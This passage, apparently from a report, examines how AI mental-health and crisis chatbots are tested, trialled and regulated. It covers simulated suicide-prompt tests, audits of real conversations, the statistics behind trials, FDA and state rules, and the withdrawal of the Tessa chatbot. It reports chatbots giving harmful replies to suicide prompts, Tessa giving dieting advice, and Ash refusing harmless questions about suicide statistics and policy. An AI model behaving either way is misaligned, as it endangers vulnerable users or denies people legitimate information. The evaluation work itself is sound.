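The reported failure rates were much higher on the test prompts than in real use. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time. This rose to 10.0% after a follow-up message said the request was for a presentation. GPT-5.2's rates were 29.0% and 23.0%. Two other test sets were too easy to be informative, because Ash and the OpenAI models passed nearly every time.

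Ash's highest figure on suicide prompts, 11.27%, is the share of replies (338 of 3,000) that directly answered one of 30 questions about suicide. It is not a rate of harm, because some of those questions deserved an answer. Of the 338 direct answers, 293 were to four questions seeking advice or resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Ash almost never answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. It also declined to answer most of the harmless questions about statistics and policy, which could frustrate a student or a worried parent.

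For the real conversations, the researchers used an LLM judge to look for suicide or self-harm risk. It flagged 800 sessions, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. Psychologists read the remaining 344 and found real risk in 80. The model had given crisis resources in all but three of those 80, and all three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. The researchers report this as 0.38% of the 800 flagged sessions and 0.015% of all conversations.

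The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged sessions, so at most 536 contained any, and three failures in 536 is 0.56%. Among the 80 sessions with confirmed risk that the classifier had missed, the model failed in 3.8%, which is the most relevant figure for judging how well the model works as a backup.

### Why the two sets of results differ

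The simulated tests and the audit measured different things, so their results do not show that simulated tests exaggerate danger. The tests used the model without the classifier or banner, which is a sensible way to examine it because the model is the last protection for users whose risk the classifier misses. VERA-MH likewise scores only a chatbot's text and does not account for banners, pop-ups or staff who might step in. Neither approach tests the whole service that users get, so a developer should test the model alone and then run the same conversations through the complete product.

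The audit also defined failure differently from the tests. Most test prompts were attempts to obtain harmful content, whereas the audit counted sessions in which someone at risk received no crisis resources. If the model had written something harmful while the banner appeared, the audit would have counted that session as a success. The psychologists did not read the 456 sessions that the classifier had caught.

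The test could not detect risk that both the judge and the classifier missed. Nobody on the research team read the 19,200 sessions that the judge did not flag, so the three known failures are a minimum. The judge's instructions also excluded some sessions from flagging, such as those in which the user was resisting an urge to self-harm and had ways of coping. If one in a thousand of the unflagged sessions contained an unanswered risk, there would be about 19 more failures, for a total of about 22.

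Psychologists could better estimate how many failures were missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions. If they read 1,000 and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 58 of the 19,200 unflagged sessions contained one.

The results from different months are also hard to compare. All three failures came from September 2025 and none from December, but the researchers had tightened the rule for sending sessions to the psychologists. A session qualified in September if the judge flagged it in any of four runs, but by December it had to be flagged in three. Ash may have improved, or the stricter rule may have hidden some failures.

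Even so, the audit found conversations that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a private code with Ash in which shapes and colors stood for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later sent the symbols on their own, the classifier did not flag them, but the model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. With users' consent, conversations like this can become new test scenarios. They are also a reason to keep monitoring a service after release.

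### How many conversations can rule out a rare failure

A system can handle 3,000 simulated crises without a failure and still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That limit is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, so for 3,000 conversations it is about 0.1%.

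| Conversations with no failure | 95% upper limit | Failures per million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the recommended VERA-MH test) | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 718 (one run of DistressBench) | 0.4% | 4,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Whether a failure rate of up to 0.1% is acceptable depends on how many people use the service. For an app with 1,000 crisis conversations a year, it means at most about one failure a year. If each of the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users in OpenAI's estimate had one such conversation a week, the same rate would allow up to 1,200 failures a week.

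The upper limit on the failure rate is higher when a test does find failures. For the three failures in 800 flagged Ash sessions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 1.1%, so the data are compatible with a rate nearly three times the reported 0.38%. The interval does not account for sessions that nobody read.

The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on the judge. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, 3,000 conversations without a recorded failure give a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This assumes the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, running more conversations won't uncover that kind.

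Adding a new question to a test helps more than repeating an old one. Stamatis and colleagues asked each of their 30 suicide questions 100 times, which gave 3,000 replies per model. Of the six most dangerous questions, GPT-5.1 answered one directly 81 times out of 100 and the other five only once in 500 attempts. Without the question it answered 81 times, the measured failure rate would have been 0.2% instead of 13.7%. Repeating a question 100 times measures how reliably a model handles that question, but is weak evidence of how it would handle the next one a user might ask. A system that never failed on 30 independently chosen questions could still fail on nearly 10% of other questions of that kind.

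These limits apply only to conversations like those in the test. Clinicians choose scenarios to cover important risks, not to match how often each occurs among users. The failure rate in such a test could be higher than in real use, because the scenarios are difficult, or lower, because real users write in ways nobody thought to include. To estimate the rate in real use, a developer would have to weight the scenarios by how common they are, which requires data from real conversations.

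### Conduct and benefit

These tests produce only process measures. A developer with good results can claim that the system usually recognizes a crisis, asks about it and offers a route to help under the conditions tested. That is useful to know before release, and a bad result is a strong reason to delay, but good results are not evidence that users benefit. Belli and colleagues state that VERA-MH tests safety and not effectiveness, and Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow users and measure clinical outcomes.

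In one of the three Ash failures, the model helped a user through an urge to self-harm but gave no crisis resources. The user later commented that the urge had gone after the conversation. One grateful comment doesn't prove that Ash caused the improvement, and omitting the resources was still a risk. But by the audit's measure, a conversation would have been a success if a banner had appeared, even if the user had left in despair.

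Making simulated users more realistic won't solve this problem. A developer could have them rate their distress before and after the chat, and the ratings might fall by a plausible amount, but they would show only one language model's prediction of how a person would react to another model.

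## Running trials with distressed users

After a system does well on simulated conversations, the developer must still test whether it helps real people and decide whom to enroll first. A bad reply would probably do the least harm to people at low risk, but results from them may not apply to people in crisis. A sensible program therefore starts with few users and many staff, and admits people at higher risk only when earlier results justify it.

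### Therabot and the staff behind it

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) reports the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, a smartphone app from Dartmouth College called Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot immediately and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks and remained available without prompts for another four.

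Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes within the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Dartmouth also quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, as saying that the results match those of outpatient therapy. The trial didn't test this because it had no therapy group. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active control.

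The trial wasn't designed to test crisis support. The researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Suicidal thoughts still came up, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as these and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

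Users sent about 260 messages each, so staff acted on roughly one message in 940. Those actions included 14 safety interventions for every 100 people in the Therabot group over eight weeks. At that rate, a service with a million similar users would need about 2,500 safety interventions a day.

When Therabot's software detected high risk, a button flashed on the screen that could connect the user to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line, and a staff member called or texted, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. The chatbot kept talking even if the user ignored the button and the calls. Jacobson argues that shutting down the conversation could do serious harm. That is plausible, but the trial didn't compare continuing the conversation with ending it.

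The trial's results therefore apply to the app together with its staff, not to the same model released without anyone monitoring it. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

### Rules for three stages

There is no agreed standard for who may enter such trials or when to stop them. The table gives one reasonable set of rules, which a developer and an ethics committee would need to adapt to the service.

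| | Supervised pilot | Trial at lower risk | Trial beside a human service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Adults in mild or moderate distress with no plan or intent to die, who give a phone number and location | Adults who want support, including those with suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent | Anyone the human chat service accepts, except people who have begun an attempt |
| Consent | Before the first chat, with a separate page about calls from staff | The same, plus an explanation of random assignment | A short request before the chat and a fuller one afterward |
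| Monitoring | Staff read every conversation and answer alerts within minutes | Staff answer alerts whenever the chat is open and read a random sample of the rest | A counselor follows each chat and can take over at once |
| Stopping | Pause after any missed crisis | Pause if more users get worse than in the comparison group, or if staff fall behind on alerts | Stop if counselors take over too late, or if users do clearly worse than with a counselor |

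The developer should write the stopping rules before enrolling anyone, and people outside the company should apply them. Suppose a pilot can tolerate missing at most 1% of crises. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of three or more misses in the first 50 conversations with real risk would be about 1.4%, so three misses would be a good reason to end the pilot. Even one miss should pause it while clinicians look for the cause, because the model may repeat the fault with other users. No misses in 50 would be weak reassurance, since the true rate could still be about 6%.

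Stopping a trial early because the system seems to help requires a stricter significance threshold. A developer who checks the results five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" benefit even if the system has no effect.

### When staff try to reach users

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports something close to a supervised pilot, which tested whether counselors could respond to at-risk users of a wellness chatbot called Sona. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Sona helped anyone.

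The study included people with suicidal thoughts. The researchers screened 624 adults in April 2026 and another 650 in July, using a depression questionnaire that included a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm in the past two weeks. In the April group, 13% reported such thoughts, compared with 20.5% in the July group, which admitted only people with at least mild depression or anxiety symptoms.

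Any such answer alerted the counselors, who first tried to call after about 11 minutes on average. They reached 25 of the 81 people (31%) who triggered alerts in the first group. In the second group they also tried text messages, and reached 73 of 172 (42%). A pilot might set targets in advance, such as moving on if staff reach at least 80% of flagged users and stopping if they reach fewer than 60%. Sona would have fallen below the 60% threshold in both groups, despite the quick response.

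Detecting suicidal thoughts seems to have been the easier part. In the second group, a language model also screened each conversation for them. On a separate set of test conversations labeled by experts, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only two of 309 without signs of a crisis. But in the study the model screened conversations only after they had ended, so it couldn't have interrupted a dangerous exchange.

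Of the 56 people in the first group whom counselors never reached by phone, 48 kept using the chatbot, Sona, and had 444 more conversations with it. A counselor who could join the chat might have reached some of them.

The most serious case shows the risk of relying on staff to reach participants after an alert. One participant triggered an alert at the start, and staff tried phone, email and text without success. They did not know how much danger the person was in until 30 days later, when the person triggered another alert, replied to a text, and told the counselor about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The counselor asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The person denied any intent to die and stayed home.

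Most alerts were much less urgent. Counselors completed 71 risk assessments in the second group. Thirty found no risk, 40 found some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and one was the case above. Each alert still took staff time. The 650 users' conversations triggered 50 alerts in 30 days, so those of 100,000 similar users would trigger about 250 a day, plus alerts from questionnaires. Counselors worked around the clock on weekdays, but eight of the 50 conversation alerts came on weekends.

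A slower response may be acceptable in a study that doesn't offer support. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes smartphone surveys that repeatedly asked young people about suicidal thoughts. Those who rated their urge to kill themselves at nine or ten out of ten were told to expect a call from staff within 12 hours. If staff couldn't reach them within two hours of first trying, they notified an emergency contact. Twelve hours is too long for a service that people turn to in a crisis.

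A brief on-screen notice is also not enough for consent. Sona's app told users that someone might call, but several of the seven people interviewed afterward said the call surprised them, including some who remembered the notice. One suggested a separate sign-up page that plainly warned about calls. Another was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts to an unexpected caller. Both problems are easier to fix before a user is in crisis.

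### Trials in people at lower risk

Trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety often exclude people at risk of suicide. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* instead excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. But being in treatment is a poor measure of a person's risk, since a suicidal person who wasn't in treatment could have enrolled and someone stable on antidepressants could not.

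This trial compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with both ChatGPT and no chatbot, so it had the active control that Therabot's trial lacked. Among its 147 participants, depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Both figures are below the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest meaningful change.

The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any outcome. For depression, the estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations in ChatMind's favor, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 in its favor to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Either chatbot could be considerably better than the other, so the trial doesn't show that they are equally good. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

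The researchers asked people in the no-chatbot group not to use any chatbot for psychological support for three weeks. That is a reasonable request for volunteers who weren't seeking treatment, but it would be wrong to ask it of someone in crisis. The researchers also had no sure way of knowing who complied.

*Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a randomized study of AI-generated stress support, did not recruit people in crisis either. Its researchers gave participants crisis numbers and had a plan for anyone who seemed at serious risk. They flagged nobody, but they hadn't asked about suicide. The Sona researchers did ask, and found suicidal or self-harm thoughts in about one in eight people in their more general group. Researchers testing "low-risk" users therefore need to ask every participant about suicide to find out who is at risk, and have staff ready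 to respond.

There is also an argument for including more than low-risk users in trials. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that many people use general-purpose chatbots in acute distress, even though experts mostly advise against using AI as a crisis resource. Excluding these people from trials leaves them using chatbots without a researcher monitoring them.

The strongest objection to trials with people in crisis is that they could attract people who would otherwise have talked to a counselor, and could make an unproven system look trustworthy. These risks justify making a counselor available throughout any such trial, but they don't justify avoiding trials.

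### Two trials of steps toward human help

Two earlier trials did enroll people in crisis, but they tested only short automated messages that encouraged people to contact a crisis service. Neither used generative AI.

The first trial took place in 2017 on Koko, the peer-support platform. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Software and human moderators later flagged posts by 1,580 of these users as signs of a possible crisis, and all of the flagged users saw a list of crisis services. Users of one version were then asked how likely they were to use the list. Those who said they weren't very likely to use it could pick a reason, such as fear of the police, and read a short response to it.

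Several hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. But only 41.3% of the flagged users answered. If none of the others used a service, the shares of the full groups were 20.5% and 16.1%. If people who had used a service were more willing to answer in one group than in the other, the true difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

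One message to users who feared the police is also questionable. It said that less than 1% of hotline calls lead to active rescue. That may be true across all calls, but in the reports that Drapeau compiled, about a quarter of calls involving imminent risk led to a dispatch without consent. A user at that level of risk could feel deceived.

Koko's users had agreed to research only by accepting its terms of service. The app didn't record their ages, but the average age in a separate survey was 18, so many were probably minors. In the trial's defense, everyone in the control group got the usual crisis list. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about experiments on apps like this. The outcry over Koko's later test of GPT-3 suggests they should know a good deal.

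The Dutch helpline 113 adapted the idea for its anonymous online self-test. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt et al.) reports a trial in people aged 16 and over whose scores indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who did not expect to contact the helpline. Visitors could join the study or just take the test. The researchers sent people who already planned to contact the helpline straight to its contact details, so the trial didn't delay them.

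The trial randomly assigned 1,222 people to either a message that addressed their reason for hesitating or the usual advice, and 772 completed it. Among those who completed it, the message did not increase use of the helpline link, the main outcome (33.1% against 35.7% with the usual advice; odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). Counting everyone who left early as not having used the link gives 20.0% and 23.5%.

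The Koko result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.45, which is outside the Dutch interval. Differences between the trials might explain this. Koko relied on what users said hours later, whereas 113 recorded whether they used the link. 113 also asked its control group why they were hesitating, which Koko did not do. If thinking about that question is what encourages people to seek help, the Dutch comparison would have missed the effect.

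Without the control group, 113 could also easily have made the serious mistake of concluding that its new message had tripled use of the helpline link. About a third of people used the link in the trial, while normally fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the helpline's contact page. But people who got the usual advice used the link at least as often as those who got the new message.

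The trial also shows that people with severe suicidal thoughts will join research. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited their participants between early October and early December 2022, faster than they had expected.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants a trial needs depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how large an effect the researchers want to detect. The examples below use the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

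For a score such as distress, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a difference of 0.3, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.09, or about 175.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

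where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. If 5% of one group attempt suicide and 4% of the other do, n is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700.

| Outcome | Illustrative difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Distress score | 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Feeling more suicidal after the chat | 10% instead of 7% | 1,350 |
| Suicide attempt | 4% instead of 5% | 6,700 |
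| Death by suicide | 80 instead of 100 per 100,000 | 350,000 |

These rates are illustrative. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is a plausible guess for distress, but it may be too hopeful. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression. In eight studies of anxiety, the pooled effect was close to zero. Most of these programs lasted longer than a single crisis chat. If the true effect on distress were 0.15, a trial would need about 700 people in each group, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

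A trial large enough to detect a benefit can easily be too small to detect harm. With 175 people in each group, a rise from 7% to 10% in the share who feel more suicidal would mean about 17 people instead of 12. Chance alone often produces a difference that size, so a finding of "no significant harm" from such a trial doesn't show that the system is safe.

The formulas give the number of people with outcome data, so the trial has to enroll more people than that. If only 41% answered the follow-up questions, as on Koko, researchers would need to enroll about 425 people in each group to get answers from 175. Enrolling more people would not reduce bias from the missing answers.

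A trial that assigns whole hotline centers instead of individuals, as the staggered rollout of ASIST training did, also needs more people. Users of the same center tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of users per center and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between centers. With 50 users per center and a ρ of 0.02, the sample size roughly doubles, from 175 to about 350 per group.

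Judging by the table, a small pilot can test whether staff respond in time, a trial with a few hundred people can measure distress, and one with a few thousand can measure how many users get worse. Only a national health system or a very large company could run a trial large enough to measure the effect on deaths.

### A trial beside human counselors

In the third stage, a human chat service could randomly assign consenting users to an AI system or a counselor. A counselor would follow each AI conversation and take over in the same chat window if the user asked, if software detected high risk, or if the conversation seemed to be going badly. The Sona results strongly support using the same window, because so few people answered the phone.

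The service should first practice these handovers with role-players. It should time users' wait and check that the counselor has read the conversation and doesn't make the person repeat everything. If each counselor watches three chats in the trial, the results don't apply to a service where each watches thirty.

Someone who has just opened a crisis chat can't be expected to read four pages about research. The service could tell users in a short notice that it is testing an AI, that a counselor will follow the conversation, and that they can have a counselor instead. It could explain the trial more fully after the chat and let users withdraw their data. Users who decline should get a counselor as quickly as they would have without the trial.

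Researchers must analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people handed over to a counselor. Leaving those people out would mean judging the AI only on the conversations that went well. But including them can make a bad system look better than it is, because good counselors improve its results. If counselors take over 40% of the AI chats and the two groups end up equally distressed, the trial has tested an AI with a great deal of human help. Researchers should therefore report how often counselors took over, and why, beside the main result.

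### When "no worse than a counselor" proves little

The natural claim for such a trial is that the AI does as well as a counselor. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to establish this, as the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT showed. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide beforehand on the largest disadvantage they would accept, called the margin. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage is below the margin.

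Suppose users rate their distress from 0 to 10, and the margin is 0.5 points. After the chat, the counselor group averages 6.0 and the AI group 6.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 points in the AI's favor to 0.4 points against it. Since 0.4 is less than 0.5, the AI passes.

But suppose similar people with no chat would have averaged 6.2. Then the counselors lowered distress by only 0.2 points, and the AI, which might be 0.4 points worse than the counselors, could have left users worse off than no chat while still qualifying as non-inferior.

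Researchers normally avoid this by making the margin smaller than the established effect of the older treatment. If earlier trials had shown that a counselor lowers distress by 1 point compared with no chat, an AI that met a margin of 0.5 would keep at least half of that benefit, provided the counselors did as well in the new trial. Crisis chat has no such earlier trials, so any margin is a guess. Spahn and colleagues call for these trials where feasible.

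A narrower margin also makes the trial more expensive because it requires more participants. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and no true difference between the services, a margin of 0.5 points requires about 390 people in each group, while a margin of 0.25 requires nearly 1,600. A developer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to argue for the wider margin.

Careless research can also help an AI pass a non-inferiority trial. A poor questionnaire makes two services look alike, which makes it harder to show that a treatment works in an ordinary trial but easier for the AI to pass this one. The SIDAS would do this if users completed it an hour after the chat, because it covers the past month. Frequent takeovers by counselors have a similar effect.

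If nobody knows how much good a hotline's current service does, a non-inferiority result can't support a claim that the AI helps people, but it can still help the hotline judge whether its users would lose anything by talking to an AI.

To support that claim, the trial needs a third group with no chat, which is hard to justify when counselors are available but easier when they are all busy. A hotline could randomly assign people already waiting for a counselor to either an AI chat or the usual waiting message, without changing anyone's place in line. It could then ask both groups about their distress just before a counselor answers. The 988 network's rules don't currently allow this, but hotlines outside it could try. The trial would measure effects over only a few minutes, but it would compare an AI chat with no chat among people who had contacted a hotline for help.

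## Deciding on release and re-testing after changes

Simulated tests and trials give a developer good evidence on some questions and little on others. People disagree about how much proof is needed before the service is released.

### How much proof to demand

One argument for requiring little evidence before release is that hotlines never had to meet a high standard. Congress created a national crisis number without a trial showing that hotlines help callers, so requiring trials of AI support chat can look like a double standard.

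Developers made related arguments in November 2025 to outside advisers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that existing rules already address the major risks of low-risk wellness products. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior Therabot researcher, warned against expecting perfection and compared chatbots to self-driving cars, for which human performance is the benchmark. The summary doesn't record anyone citing hotlines.

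The best reply to the double-standard argument is that the lack of hotline trials is a gap in the evidence, and it doesn't make an untested chatbot any safer. AI developers can also collect much of the missing evidence more cheaply than hotlines could. Jacobson's benchmark requires evidence too, because showing that a chatbot matches counselors means measuring both. The double-standard argument is much stronger against requiring proof that an app prevents deaths. No app could provide that proof before release, so a regulator who demanded it would in effect ban these services.

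Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the same meeting that any AI therapy tool needs rigorous clinical trials, and he criticized the FDA for clearing earlier digital devices on limited evidence. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, called for randomized trials and argued that the line between wellness products and medical devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Committee members worried about bias "magnified at scale", a version of the concern that a fault in one model affects every user who triggers it.

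That concern justifies strict testing, but a trial is a poor way to find such a fault. If a fault affects one user in 2,000, a trial with 500 chatbot users has a 78% chance of missing it. After release to a million people, it would affect about 500. Varied simulated tests, a slow rollout and a quick way to withdraw the system offer more protection against rare faults than a somewhat larger trial.

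Others point out that people already confide in untested chatbots, so delaying a tested one has a downside. Jacobson urged the FDA to consider this unregulated use and to support purpose-built systems. Saltz and Leibowicz raise a related concern about design, that a chatbot may cause harm by cutting off someone in crisis.

Whether delaying release harms users depends on what they would do otherwise. Suppose a tested chatbot lowers distress by half a point more than writing to an untested chatbot or telling nobody, but by one point less than talking to a counselor. If 10% of its users would otherwise have talked to a counselor, releasing it helps users by 0.35 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1). If 40% would have, releasing it leaves users 0.1 points worse off on average. The break-even share is one third. These figures are invented, but a developer who argues that delay harms users should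 estimate the real ones. The developer should also show that the tested chatbot is better than the untested ones, which the ChatMind trial did not show.

A reasonable compromise is to require more proof for larger claims. Simulated tests and practice handovers to staff should come before any release to people in distress. A company that wants to advertise a benefit or replace counselors should first have a randomized comparison that supports doing so.

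### What the FDA and its advisers want

Most AI support chat never goes through FDA review. According to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. The maker's claims, the product's design and its distribution can all show that intent. FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that meets this definition, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

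The November meeting focused on products intended as medical devices, although several speakers also raised the use of general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, reports that the list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 and still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

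The advisers discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Before release, they wanted trials that used a stronger comparison than a waiting list, excluded few patients, and measured both symptoms and daily functioning. They also wanted to know how often the system misses safety problems, and suggested that clinicians oversee it at first. After release, they wanted the maker to watch for declining performance, overuse and harm, and to keep the product from gradually being put to new uses. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that this monitoring should mirror the evidence collected before release.

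They were more cautious about selling the chatbot without a prescription. They would consider this only for people with mild, already diagnosed depression, and wanted evidence as strong as they wanted for supervised use. For children and adolescents, they wanted large pediatric trials.

The FDA has not turned this advice into a rule. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all kinds of medical devices. The agency's page for the paper states that it is not guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. The comment period closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of responses. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal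 policy could be months or years away.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the paper's ideas. A maker would first test a device's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, much as licensing bodies examine clinicians, and then confirm the results in a more realistic setting. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the system runs on live cases without affecting anyone's care. A hotline could do this by having a model draft replies that only researchers see. This would test the model's replies to real messages, but not how users would react to them.

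The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. For AI support chat, this trade makes sense only for harms that monitoring would detect quickly. Reviewers can find missed crises in transcripts within days, but they can't see that someone put off calling a doctor for three months, so a developer should study that kind of harm before a wide release. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) claims that the government already lets developers release medical AI to patients before proving it is safe, but a brief notice from a news aggregator is weak evidence of such a major change.

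### Crisis protocols and proof of benefit

State laws cover many products that the FDA does not review, but they mostly regulate what a chatbot does in a crisis rather than whether it helps.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, a definition that could include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to show that users are better off.

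The number of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software has become better at detecting them, or because it flags more people by mistake.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

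In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A company therefore couldn't sell its chatbot as therapy in Illinois even after an excellent trial. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, which gives companies a reason to avoid calling their products therapy.

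In the European Union, software with a medical purpose needs a clinical evaluation of its safety and intended benefit, followed by monitoring once it is on the market. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are interacting with AI. Britain's medicines and devices regulator considers a mental health tool's intended purpose and what it does when deciding whether it is a medical device.

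| Rules | Products covered | Crisis protocol | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Medical devices, except some low-risk software | Part of managing risk | Required in some form |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Required, with published details | Not required |
| New York companion law | AI companions | Required | Not required |
| Illinois therapy law | Services offered as therapy | Not addressed | Does not permit AI to provide therapy alone |
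| EU and UK device rules | Products with a medical purpose | Part of managing risk | Required |

A company can therefore comply with the California and New York laws without finding out whether any user it referred reached a crisis service. Buyers such as hotlines and health insurers should not treat compliance as evidence that a product works.

### How Tessa changed after its trial

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, had to withdraw Tessa, a chatbot that delivered a short course meant to prevent eating disorders. An earlier version of Tessa had done well in a randomized trial.

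*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

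The researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, but they could still go wrong. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who, when asked when she had felt best about her body, answered that it was when she was underweight. Tessa responded with praise. The team read transcripts at least once a month, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users during the study, and rewrote replies that caused problems. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

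Tessa appeared on NEDA's website in February 2022, according to Futurism. Later that year Cass, the company that operated it, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, which allowed Tessa to write replies that no researcher had approved.

On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and move toward AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA attributed the closure to rising demand, longer waits and the legal liability of relying largely on volunteers. Helpline workers had recently unionized, and one called the decision "union busting, plain and simple". NEDA later said that it had decided on the helpline and Tessa separately, and had not meant to suggest that a chatbot could offer the same human connection.

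In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa gave her targets for losing weight and restricting calories. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after receiving screenshots.

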